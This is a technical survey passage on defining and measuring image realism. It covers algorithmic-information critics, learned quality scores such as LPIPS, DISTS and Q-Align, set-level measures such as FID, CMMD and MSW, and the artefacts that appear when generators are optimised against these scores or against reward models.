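$$U^B(x_1,\dots,x_B)=\log\sum_n\pi_n\prod_{b=1}^{B}Q_n(x_b)-\log\prod_{b=1}^{B}P(x_b),$$

and its average per image is at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)-\frac{1}{B}\log(1/\pi_Q)$. The cost of describing the generator is now spread over the batch. Suppose a generator always outputs the same convincing portrait, and both $-\log P$ and the shortest description of the portrait come to 6,790 bits. The lower limit is then about 0 for one image, 3,400 bits per image for two and 6,100 for ten. A program that picks from 1,000 stored photographs has an even chance of repeating itself within 38 outputs, and the second copy of a photograph takes only a few bits to describe.

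Theis presents the batched critic as a model of an observer with limited memory. A no-reference score corresponds to an observer with no memory, so the hundredth copy of a portrait scores the same as the first. A divergence corresponds to unlimited memory. Human raters are somewhere in between, because they usually see a stream of images and can learn which patterns recur in a generator's output. The batched score equals the sum of the scores given by an ideal observer who sees the images one by one and updates the probability of each explanation after each image.

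### Three limits

No program can compute $K$ for every input. Compressing an input can prove that a short description exists, but not that it is the shortest. Any practical version of the critic can therefore miss signs that an image is unrealistic. Theis has defined a single number for realism, which weakens the claim that nobody can define what people are judging. But the number can't serve as a training objective because nobody can calculate it.

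The critic is also stricter than human sight. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, so if $P$ is a fair coin, $U$ is close to a million bits for these digits, although they look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them. Theis concludes that passing the critic is sufficient for high perceptual quality but not necessary. Including fewer programs in $S$ could imitate human limits, but he leaves open which programs to include.

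Even the claim of sufficiency depends on having enough images. For example, describing a generator that is perfect except that it gives people six fingers means describing almost everything about how photographs look, which takes far more bits than a single small image contains. The lower limit for one image therefore guarantees nothing, although a person would spot the extra finger immediately. With a large enough batch, the critic would detect the fault.

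Finally, the formula requires $P$, so somebody has to decide which images count as real and then estimate their probabilities. Theis thinks it is reasonable to assume $P$ is available, given how good generative models have become. Most diffusion models give only a bound or an estimate for an image's probability, but *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) describes how to train a network that outputs a normalized density. The network would still rate any fault common in its training images, such as a watermark, as realistic.

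### Algorithmic realism in compression theory

Information theorists have found a use for the critic that doesn't require computing it. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) starts from a mismatch between theory and practice in image compression. In theory, if realism means matching the distribution of real images exactly, the programs that compress and rebuild an image must share a large supply of random numbers. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* notes that this supply can be much larger than the compressed file. By its formula, which holds for many distributions, compressing a source with 1,000 bits of entropy to 100 bits takes about 900 shared random bits. But no one has reported a neural codec that needs anything like this much shared randomness.

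The program needs the random numbers to produce varied images. Without them, it can rebuild at most $2^{100}$ different images from 100-bit files, far fewer than the source can produce. An observer who had seen them all would notice the limited variety, but no one looks at that many images.

Hamdi and colleagues therefore require the rebuilt data to satisfy critics that inspect individual outputs or batches. They define a critic as any function $\delta$ for which

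$$\sum_x P(x)\,2^{\delta(x)}\le 1.$$

This limits false alarms, since real data scores $c$ or more with probability at most $2^{-c}$. One critic measures how often heads occurs. Another measures the longest run of heads, which is usually about 10 in 1,000 fair flips but tends to be shorter when people make up a sequence. Subtracting the file size produced by a lossless compression program from $-\log P(x)$ also gives a critic. The universal critic is at least as sensitive as all of these, up to a constant for each. Hamdi and colleagues point out that the formula with $K$ needs a correction to be universal across sequences of every length, but this may not matter for images of a fixed size.

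A compression method with no randomness can provably satisfy all such critics and still reach the best possible balance of file size and distortion for realistic outputs. In the proof, the possible outputs are drawn at random from $P$ in advance, so each looks like a real sample. The universal critic can't be computed, but the compression program only has to pass it and doesn't need to compute it.

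The result holds if the number of images the critic inspects together grows more slowly than exponentially with image size. If the batch grows faster than the number of possible images, the requirement amounts to matching the distribution, and shared randomness is needed again. For sequences of 1,000 coin flips, the critic would have to inspect more than $2^{1000}$ sequences at once. How much randomness is needed between these extremes is still open.

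This explanation for the missing random numbers is convincing, but it doesn't show that any particular codec produces realistic pictures. The main theorems treat an image as a long series of independent symbols, although the pixels in a real image are not independent. The theorems also require only that each critic's average score stay below some limit as the series gets longer, and this limit can differ between critics.

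### Approximations that a computer can calculate

Serrà and colleagues replaced $K$ with the size of a losslessly compressed file. They developed the score to detect outliers, which are images of a different kind from those a model was trained on. Theis later cited the score as support for his definition. The table shows their results for Glow, another model trained on CIFAR10. Each figure is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random training image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The typicality column scores each image by its distance from the average log-likelihood. PNG is a common image format, and FLIF is a newer one that makes smaller files.

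| Outliers | Probability alone | Typicality | Minus PNG size | Minus FLIF size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.794 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR100 (similar photographs) | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.683 | 0.736 |

Subtracting the file size improves on probability alone in every row, and FLIF does better than PNG, as expected if smaller files are closer to $K$. But the choice of format can matter a lot. When Glow was trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits, FLIF gave 0.997 and JPEG2000 gave 0.493. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a similar correction to diffusion models and reports results comparable to the best from other generative models.

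The outliers in these tests are much cruder than the faults of a modern image generator. The similar photographs were the hardest to separate, but some show the same kinds of animals and vehicles as the training set and are arguably not outliers. The tests also used fixed images that nobody had optimised for a good score. File size has no useful gradient, and Theis leaves open whether a differentiable substitute could withstand optimisation.

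Theis finds another approximation in score distillation, a method for making three-dimensional models from text. A program renders a view of the object, adds noise to get $z$, and uses an image diffusion model to work out how the object should change to fit the prompt $y$. With classifier-free guidance of strength $v$, the changes raise

$$\log p(z\mid y)+v\,\log\frac{p(z\mid y)}{p(z)}.$$

Without guidance, only the first term is left, and the program searches for probable images. In the method's original experiments, this gave blurry objects, and very strong guidance worked best. With strong guidance, the ratio dominates. Its denominator $p(z)$ is a mixture over all possible prompts, much as $S$ is a mixture over all possible programs. A blurry view may be probable given the prompt, but it is almost as probable without it, so its ratio is low.

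This is a plausible account of why guidance helps, but Theis did not test it experimentally. The ratio compares the prompt only with other prompts, so it measures how specific a picture is to its text as much as how realistic it is. That may be why score distillation often produces oversaturated colours, since an exaggerated red can fit "a ripe tomato" better than a natural one. Theis suggests choosing the mixture of alternatives more deliberately, which would mean deciding in advance what kinds of unrealistic images it should cover.

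## Learned quality scores and how well they match human ratings

Nobody can calculate the universal critic, so engineers score images with formulas and networks that imitate people's judgement, most of them fitted to human ratings. One argument against a single objective is that every such score disagrees with people's judgement on some images. This claim is most likely to fail for scores used only to measure finished images, because no model has then been trained to exploit their mistakes.

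### Comparing features with an original

LPIPS, the best-known learned measure, compares two images by their features in a network trained to recognise objects. At each position in each layer $l$, the program scales the list of features to length 1. It then calculates

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat y_0$ are the scaled features of the two images, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid, and $w_l$ holds one weight for each feature. Training set the weights so that the distances predicted which of two altered patches people chose as closer to the original.

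*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* reported in 2018 how often each measure agreed with people's choices between two images. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Measure | All test patches | Patches from real image-processing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| AlexNet features, all weights equal | 68.9% | 65.0% |
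| LPIPS (AlexNet features, learned weights) | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| Another person | 73.9% | 69.5% |

LPIPS closed about three fifths of the gap between pixel error and a person in how well each agrees with human judgments. Most of the gain came from AlexNet's features, which the network had learned without any ratings of image quality. A formula can score higher than the human score in the bottom row. If four people out of five prefer one patch, a formula that picks it agrees with 80% of them, while a sixth person with an 80% chance of picking it would agree with only 68% on average.

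Retraining all of AlexNet on people's choices between artificially damaged patches, instead of just the weights on its features, raised agreement on such patches from 78.7% to 80.6% but lowered it on patches produced by real programs from 65.3% to 64.3%.

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it penalises a lawn whose blades of grass have moved. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, show a case where LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR all rate a heavily compressed photograph of grass above a clean photograph of another part of the same grass. People prefer the clean one. Their own measure, DISTS, gets this case right by comparing each feature map (the grid of values for one feature) in two ways:

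$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad s=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}.$$

The texture term $l$ compares the averages of the map over the whole image, and the structure term $s$ compares its pattern position by position. The formulas follow the pattern of SSIM, including the small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) gives the full score, a weighted sum over all the feature maps:

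$$D(x,y)=1-\sum_{i,j}\big(\alpha_{ij}\,l_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,s_{ij}\big).$$

The weights add up to 1, so identical images have a distance of 0. Ding and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings and to give low distances between crops of the same texture.

The one-pixel stripes show why the weights matter. Suppose DISTS used only two maps, pixel brightness and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. The shifted stripes have the right average contrast but the opposite brightness pattern, so they lose $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on brightness structure. Flat grey has neither contrast nor pattern, so it loses $\alpha+\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on average contrast. DISTS therefore scores the shifted stripes as closer to the original than flat grey only if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. MSE and SSIM get this comparison wrong, but fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to human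 ratings can make DISTS get it right.

### Scoring an image on its own

NIQE needs neither an original nor human ratings. It subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. In undamaged photographs, the resulting values follow a fairly regular bell-shaped curve, which blur, noise and compression distort in different ways. NIQE describes the curve with 36 numbers for each patch of the image. It then compares their average $\nu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ with the values $\nu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ from a collection of good photographs:

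$$\mathrm{NIQE}=\sqrt{(\nu-\nu_0)^{\top}\Big(\frac{\Sigma+\Sigma_0}{2}\Big)^{-1}(\nu-\nu_0)}.$$

A lower value means the image's statistics are closer to the collection's. The formula doesn't account for what the picture shows, so a face with three eyes and natural-looking skin could score well.

Other scores are trained directly on human ratings. *MUSIQ* (2021) describes a network of about 27 million parameters whose input is patches of 32 × 32 pixels from the full-size image and two smaller copies. This lets the network use both the fine detail that shrinking would remove and the overall composition. Its predictions had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.916 on one collection of photographs and 0.646 on another.

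The newest kind of score uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In *Q-ALIGN*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues observed that human raters learn to judge with words such as "good" and "poor", and trained a model to do the same. Training requires turning average ratings into words. *AIS 2024 Challenge on Video Quality Assessment of User-Generated Content* (2024) describes a video version that does this by dividing the range of ratings into five equal parts. If ratings run from 1 to 5, a rating above 3.4 and up to 4.2 becomes "good".

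To score a new image, the program takes the model's probability $p_i$ for each of the five words and calculates a weighted average, as *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024) sets out:

$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,p_i .$$

Q-Align's score is an average of five ratings, from 1 for "bad" to 5 for "excellent", weighted by the probability the model gives each. For example, probabilities of 5% for "bad", 10% for "poor", 25% for "fair", 45% for "good" and 15% for "excellent" give a score of 3.55. The average can rank two images even when the model would call both "good". Q-Align has 8.2 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as MUSIQ.

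### Fourteen thousand enlarged photographs

In *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of these scores on super-resolution. They shrank photographs by a factor of two or four, sometimes adding blur, noise or JPEG compression, and enlarged them again with ten diffusion methods and four older ones. They selected 10,000 diffusion images and 4,000 others from more than 1.1 million results. More than 80 people rated the selected images on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent", giving 205,578 ratings in total and at least 13 for each image. The raters saw neither the small input nor the original, so they judged how good each picture looked, not how faithful it was.

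Kukuzei and colleagues compared the average ratings with 51 versions of automatic scores, 21 that use the original and 30 that don't. The table gives rank correlations for some of them, with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better.

| Score | Uses the original? | Older methods | Diffusion methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align | No | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| TOPIQ | Yes | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| A-FINE | Yes | 0.79 | 0.31 |
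| LPIPS (VGG features) | Yes | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| DISTS | Yes | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| PSNR | Yes | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| MUSIQ | No | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| NIQE | No | 0.36 | Just below 0 |
| Median of all 51 | | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Of the 51, a successor of Q-Align had the highest correlation on diffusion images, at 0.43. Only two did better on diffusion images than on the older images, where both had correlations close to zero or negative.

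LPIPS was a clear improvement on pixel error in 2018, but it beats PSNR by only 0.04 on diffusion images, compared with 0.13 on images from the older methods.

### Why agreement fell

One explanation is that the scoring networks were trained on images whose faults differ from those that diffusion methods produce. Most collections of rated images contain pictures degraded by blur, noise or compression, or the output of older programs, which usually suffers from blur and ringing. A diffusion method is more likely to produce sharp fur in the wrong place or a slightly misshapen face. A network that has learned to treat blur as the main fault may rate such pictures highly.

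Kukuzei and colleagues tested this by training scores on super-resolved images from SRIQA-Bench, where half the methods use diffusion. Their best result, 0.50 on diffusion images, came from a small vision-language model that they first trained to imitate a larger one, which had reached 0.34. Unsuitable training examples therefore explain part of the fall. But simpler retraining often failed. TOPIQ rose from 0.40 to 0.44 on diffusion images but dropped from 0.81 to 0.69 on images from older methods, and LIQE, another learned score, fell from 0.28 to −0.03 on diffusion images.

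The median dropped from 0.72 to 0.30 for scores that use the original and from 0.61 to 0.22 for scores that don't. Scores that use the original also count invented detail as an error, which raters who never saw the original have no reason to do, but this can't be the main explanation because both medians fell. A-FINE also did poorly, although Chen and colleagues fitted it to votes on diffusion-enhanced images. Those raters saw the originals and were also asked about fidelity, so they were answering a different question.

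The fall could also be partly a statistical effect. If all the diffusion images looked about equally good, even small errors in a score would scramble their order. Suppose a score equals the average rating plus an independent error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of $S$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them is

$$r=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+e^2}}.$$

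Q-Align's Pearson correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 on the other images to 0.49 on diffusion images. If its errors were the same size in both groups, the correlation would fall this much if the ratings of diffusion images were just under half as spread out as the others. Kukuzei and colleagues report the correlation for each group but not the spread of ratings, so a narrower spread could explain Q-Align's drop.

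A narrower spread can't explain all the results, because it moves a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it. The correlation for ILNIQE, a later relative of NIQE, went from 0.40 to −0.23, which is far too large a reversal to be chance with 10,000 images. People tended to prefer the diffusion images that ILNIQE scored as less natural. The limited number of raters doesn't explain the low correlations either. If the ratings of diffusion images had a standard deviation of only 0.38, and individual raters varied by 0.8, a perfect score would still have a correlation of about 0.86 with an average of 13 ratings.

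Correlations averaged over ten diffusion methods are also little help in choosing a score for a particular system, because the correlation can differ greatly from one method to another. Q-Align's correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for images from PassionSR, a diffusion system compressed to reduce computation, but only 0.18 for images from DiT4SR. PassionSR's images may vary more in quality, which would make them easier to rank.

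Kukuzei and colleagues kept only original photographs that contained a lot of detail and scored at least 3.96 on Q-Align, and they also used Q-Align's scores when choosing which enlargements to have rated. This selection may have helped or hurt Q-Align compared with other quality scores, so small differences at the top of the ranking mean little. It is less likely to have caused the gap between older and diffusion methods, because both groups went through the same procedure. The results don't cover enlargements of plain or poor photographs, which are common in everyday use.

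### Choosing between versions of one photograph

An engineer comparing super-resolution systems usually wants to know which produces the best version of the same picture. In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how well quality scores match people's preferences among such versions. They enlarged 312 photographs fourfold with seven systems, three of them based on diffusion, and had at least 15 people judge each pair of versions. For each photograph, the researchers ranked the versions by votes and by each score, then averaged the correlations between the two rankings across photographs. They repeated the analysis on BSD-SR, an existing collection of rated images made with methods from 2017 or earlier.

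| Score | DIV2K photographs, recent systems | DRealSR photographs, recent systems | BSD-SR, older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.348 | −0.354 | 0.949 |
| PSNR | −0.079 | −0.355 | 0.945 |
| LPIPS | 0.415 | −0.141 | 0.901 |
| DISTS | 0.610 | −0.102 | 0.947 |
| NIQE | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.668 |
| A-FINE | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.915 |
| RQI | 0.744 | 0.529 | 0.901 |

SSIM's ranking of the older methods matched people's almost perfectly, but its ranking of the recent ones tended towards the reverse of theirs. On DRealSR, even LPIPS and DISTS correlated negatively with human ratings. Su and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some of the original photographs are poor, so an enlargement can look better than the original it is compared with.

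PSNR has a negative correlation here but a positive one in DISRQAD, even for diffusion images. The two studies use different kinds of ranking. DISRQAD ranks thousands of images of different scenes together, including twofold and fourfold enlargements. Twofold enlargement is easier, so it tends to give a better PSNR and a better-looking picture. When Kukuzei and colleagues analysed the two sizes separately, PSNR's correlation on the older methods fell from 0.63 to 0.47 at each size. A score can therefore seem useful because it separates easy cases from hard ones, yet still be a bad guide to which system to use.

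The last row of the table is RQI, Su and colleagues' own method. It predicts the difference in average rating between two versions of the same scene, rather than the quality of one image. If one version has a rating of 3.8 and another 3.1, the network learns to output 0.7 for the first compared with the second, and −0.7 the other way round. During training, any version can serve as the reference, including a damaged one, so the network can learn that a result may be better than its reference. RQI raised the correlation of an existing network, MANIQA, on the DIV2K photographs from 0.624 to 0.744, without any ratings of the recent systems. But its correlation on DRealSR was only 0.529, and it identified people's favourite there in 53% of cases.

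### Images on which scores do match people

The high correlations on BSD-SR are strong evidence that quality scores can match human ratings. The collection contains 54 enlargements of each of 30 photographs, from nine methods at six settings each. The differences in quality are often large and the faults are familiar ones such as blur, so a simple formula is enough.

Scores can also rank whole systems more accurately than single images, because averaging over many pictures cancels some of the errors. *A New Super-Resolution Measurement of Perceptual Quality and Fidelity* (2023) compared the average scores of ten methods with their standing in a human study. NIQE correlated strongly with people's preferences, while PSNR and SSIM correlated negatively. A developer could reasonably have used NIQE to choose among those ten methods, although in DISRQAD it was useless for ranking individual diffusion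 images.

Some quality scores predict which of two images people will judge closer to an original almost as well as any formula could. On the PieAPP dataset, which has up to 40 answers for each comparison, the model of human vision in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) came within 0.056 of the highest possible agreement with those answers, and another measure did slightly better.

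Training such a measure may not require human ratings. In *FoMo*, Lew, Jung and colleagues (2026) add noise to an image and use a diffusion model to remove it. More noise means the model has to generate more of the picture, so the share of noise serves as a label for how far the new image is from the original. Lew and colleagues produced 480,000 labelled pairs this way.

Two human studies tested the labels. In the first, 30 people ranked five altered versions of a photograph by similarity to it, and their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the labels. In the second, 28 people saw two pairs of images, made from different photographs, and chose the pair whose members looked more alike. Their choices matched the labels 90.2% of the time overall. Agreement was only 64.3% when the two pairs had nearly the same amount of noise, but people also disagreed with one another more often in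 those cases.

Lew and colleagues used the labels to train LPIPS again, with AlexNet features, and tested it on four existing collections of rated images.

| Collection | Trained on human choices | Trained on FoMo labels |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE (five kinds of conventional damage) | 0.952 | 0.948 |
| CSIQ (six kinds of conventional damage) | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| TID2013 (24 kinds of damage) | 0.779 | 0.785 |
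| PIPAL (includes images from restoration programs) | 0.622 | 0.733 |

On LIVE and CSIQ, scores trained on the older data already ranked images nearly as people did, and FoMo made no real difference. The clearest improvement was on PIPAL, the most difficult of the four. This is good evidence that better training data can fix a flawed score. However, the two human studies only used changes made by a diffusion model, so they don't show that the labels would place a colour cast or a scratch correctly on the same scale.

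### Scores for whole sets of images

The quality of one picture doesn't show whether a generator can produce variety, so researchers often compare a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet distance, known in full as the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network called Inception, trained to classify images, turns each image into a list of features. The program calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, treats each set as a normal distribution, and measures the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two:

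$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

With a single feature, FID simplifies to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. Suppose the feature follows a standard normal distribution in real images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a generator's images have feature values of −1 or 1 with equal probability, the feature also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in those images, so the generator's FID is 0. Yet an ideal judge could identify all its images as fake, because real images almost never have a value of exactly −1 or 1.

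In 2022, Parmar and colleagues showed that FID depends on the software used to shrink images to the size Inception requires, because some common programs skip the filtering that prevents aliasing. In 2023, Stein and colleagues compared FID with people's judgements and found that it did not reflect how realistic images from diffusion models looked.

In *MSW*, Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images for about 30,000 captions and saved the images from each of the last six steps, during which they gradually improve. FID first fell and then rose, wrongly suggesting that the final steps had made the images worse. FID also depends on the number of images, and was several times higher with a thirtieth as many from the same generator.

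CMMD, a successor to FID, takes features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and doesn't assume that they follow a normal distribution. It calculates a maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are features of two images from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ are from the other. The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones, so the result is small if images are about as similar across the two sets as within each set. With $\sigma=1$, the generator that produces only −1 and 1 gets 0.044 instead of 0. CMMD put all six stages of Stable Diffusion in the right order.

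FID and CMMD can miss faults that their networks are insensitive to. Haouchat and colleagues added a faint red and green chessboard pattern, about five grey levels strong, to 256 × 256 pixel photographs. Shrinking the images for the networks removed more than half of the pattern's strength. FID did not detect the pattern with any number of images, and CMMD detected it only with the largest sets.

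The alternative, MSW, has no trained network. It applies 24 small filters to each image, in three colour directions and at several sizes, and collects the results for each filter in a histogram. It then sorts the values from the two sets of images and compares them in order. This comparison uses the whole distribution, not only its mean and spread, so it gives a distance of 0.64 for the two-valued generator. MSW detected the chessboard pattern in every run with 128 or more images per set, and ranked the six stages of Stable Diffusion in the right order.

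MSW doesn't detect a colour cast shared by every image, and it needs several times as many images as FID or CMMD to separate photographs of different kinds of object. Like FID, it can't detect a generator that copies its training images. It also responds to differences that people can't see. In one test, it detected random noise with a standard deviation of about an eighth of a grey level. This is useful for finding hidden traces of a generator, but a developer who wants pictures to look right has little reason to remove those traces.

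## What happens when a quality score or a preference model is optimised

A score can rank existing pictures well and still be a bad training target. A ranking test uses pictures that somebody has already chosen, but training searches for the pictures that score highest, including those that score too high for their quality.

Suppose a score rates every picture correctly except for one faulty kind, which it gives the highest score. If one in 1,000 of a generator's outputs were of this kind, the score would agree with people almost perfectly on randomly chosen outputs. But a developer who generated 1,000 pictures and kept the highest-scoring one would have a 63% chance of keeping a faulty one. With 5,000 pictures, the chance would be 99%.

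Gradient descent searches more thoroughly because it doesn't rely on a faulty picture turning up by chance. Suppose that changing one pixel by one grey level moves a score up or down by 0.00001. In a picture of a million pixels, random changes of this size mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.01. If each change goes in the direction that raises the score, together they add 10 points, although a viewer would hardly see a difference. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. Collections of rated images contain plenty of random noise but almost no adversarial noise, so a high correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a score can resist such an attack.

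### Eleven measures as training objectives

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, tested measures that compare an output with its original. In their first check, they started from random noise or a heavily compressed photograph and adjusted the pixels to optimise each of 17 measures. All 17 values improved substantially. With MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several sizes), DISTS and a few others, the original photograph reappeared. With many of the rest, the final picture looked worse than the starting image.

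The measures that failed discard information before they compare the images, so many different pictures can count as perfect copies. GMSD, for instance, compares the strength of edges at each point, and its score is how much that similarity varies across the picture. Damage that is the same everywhere therefore gets a perfect score.

Ding and colleagues then chose 11 measures and, for each one, trained a separate network for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, fourfold enlargement and compression. They first trained all 44 networks to minimise absolute pixel error, then continued training each on its chosen measure. Of the 44 networks, 43 got the best value for their task on the measure they were trained on, so the optimisation had worked. Twenty-five people compared the results on 20 photographs, with the original in view.

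LPIPS and DISTS gave the best results on every task except noise removal, where absolute pixel error and MS-SSIM came first. Many of the other measures left recognisable faults and did worse than absolute pixel error, the simplest of the eleven.

| Training objective | Typical fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixel error, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur | The output resembles an average of the possible originals |
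| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ringing along edges | The formula relies heavily on the strength of edges |
| MAD | White dots | The formula uses too few statistics of the image |
| VIF | Exaggerated contrast | The formula gives extra credit for added contrast |

A measure's agreement with existing human ratings was a poor guide to how well it would work as a training objective. Of the ten measures checked on TID2013, a standard collection of distorted images, VSI had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.897, and the study's version of LPIPS had the second lowest, at 0.670. Yet LPIPS worked better than VSI as a training objective on three of the four tasks.

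The study supports the claim that optimising a score exposes where it departs from human judgement. Many networks got the best value on the measure they were trained on, yet people preferred the results of networks trained on plain pixel error. Some of the faults in their images don't occur in the usual test collections. But in three tasks, people preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS to those trained on pixel error, so this amount of optimisation still produced a net gain for both measures. Ding and colleagues caution that which faults appear depends on the network, the starting point and the optimiser.

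### Quality scores with no original

Most full-reference measures (VIF is an exception) give the original image the best possible score, though other images may tie with it. A no-reference score has no original that is guaranteed to score best, and its highest-scoring image may look unlike any photograph.

In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) added seven learned no-reference scores, one at a time, to the loss of three systems that enlarge video. Most of the scores rose when the systems trained on them, one by 83%, but four of the seven produced coloured dots and a fifth, HyperIQA, blurred the image. PSNR and SSIM hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. LPIPS got much worse, which makes it useful for detecting such damage. Adding LPIPS to the loss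 removed most of the dots, though not those caused by the NIMA score. The team concluded that the gains did not justify the artefacts, but they judged the pictures themselves rather than running a rating study.

Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*. They first compared 42 candidate scores and chose MUSIQ, which scored the version people preferred higher in 82.7% of more than 9,000 pairs of enlarged images, excluding ties. MUSIQ was much less reliable on some bad images. In another collection, each photograph came with four enhanced versions, and in about 6% of cases people judged at least one of these worse than the original. MUSIQ ranked one of these worse versions first in about a third of those cases.

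The team then continued training two super-resolution networks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}-\lambda_Q\,Q(\hat I),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, $Q(\hat I)$ is MUSIQ's score for the output and $\lambda_Q$ is 0.05. When they let the whole network change, stripes appeared in clear skies, and red and blue pixels alternated on dark rocks. The patterns were faint and about one pixel wide, like those of an adversarial attack on MUSIQ.

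The remedy was LoRA, which freezes the network and trains only a small correction to some of its layers. At rank 48, the setting for one of the networks, a 1,000 × 1,000 layer would have 96,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The restricted network can't easily produce fine patterns tailored to each picture, and most of the stripes disappeared.

Twelve volunteers compared the result with a system trained on enhanced images that people had selected. On average they preferred the new system in 69.7% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 79%. The new system was also trained on small patches chosen as the best available targets using MUSIQ scores, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the added loss. Still, it shows that optimising a fallible score can improve pictures if the optimisation is constrained.

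MUSIQ may also have begun to overstate the quality of the outputs. They averaged 70.8, while the best version of each test photograph, chosen from a set that included the full-size original, averaged 69.6. An enlargement made from less information is unlikely to be better than all of those versions. Q-Align, which was not used in training, scored the outputs slightly lower than the best versions, at 3.75 against 3.78.

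### From votes to a reward model

Developers of text-to-image generators need a score that also takes the prompt into account, and they usually fit one to votes. Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rank between four and nine generated images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. They then trained a network $f$ to give each image a score such that, for prompt $T$,

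$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(T,a)-f(T,b))}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from the leaderboards, with the network's output in place of a model's strength. If image $a$ scores 1.2 and image $b$ scores 0.2, the predicted chance that people prefer $a$ is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotators' actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they preferred $a$ and 1.31 if they preferred $b$.

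Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt affects this loss. Adding 5 to the score of every picture of a cat would leave all the predictions for cat prompts unchanged, so a picture of a cat and a picture of a cathedral that both score 1.2 needn't be equally good. The network's scores for pictures unlike any that the annotators saw are extrapolations.

ImageReward did very well as a measure. Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image systems by eye, and the average ImageReward scores put them in exactly the same order. FID's ranking had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs. Two other widely used reward models, HPS and PickScore, were made by taking CLIP, the network that matches images with text, and training it further on the same kind of human preference data.

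### Training a generator on the reward

One way to use a reward model is to pass its gradient back into the generator, as with any loss. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reward model's scores separated good results from bad only after 30 of a diffusion model's 40 steps. Their method therefore stops at a random late step, uses the generator to predict the finished picture from there, and adjusts the generator to raise that picture's reward.

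Reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient of the reward. In a popular version called GRPO, the generator makes several images for a prompt, and image $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. When all the images for a prompt are about equally good, the generator can therefore learn as much from the reward model's small errors as from real differences in quality.

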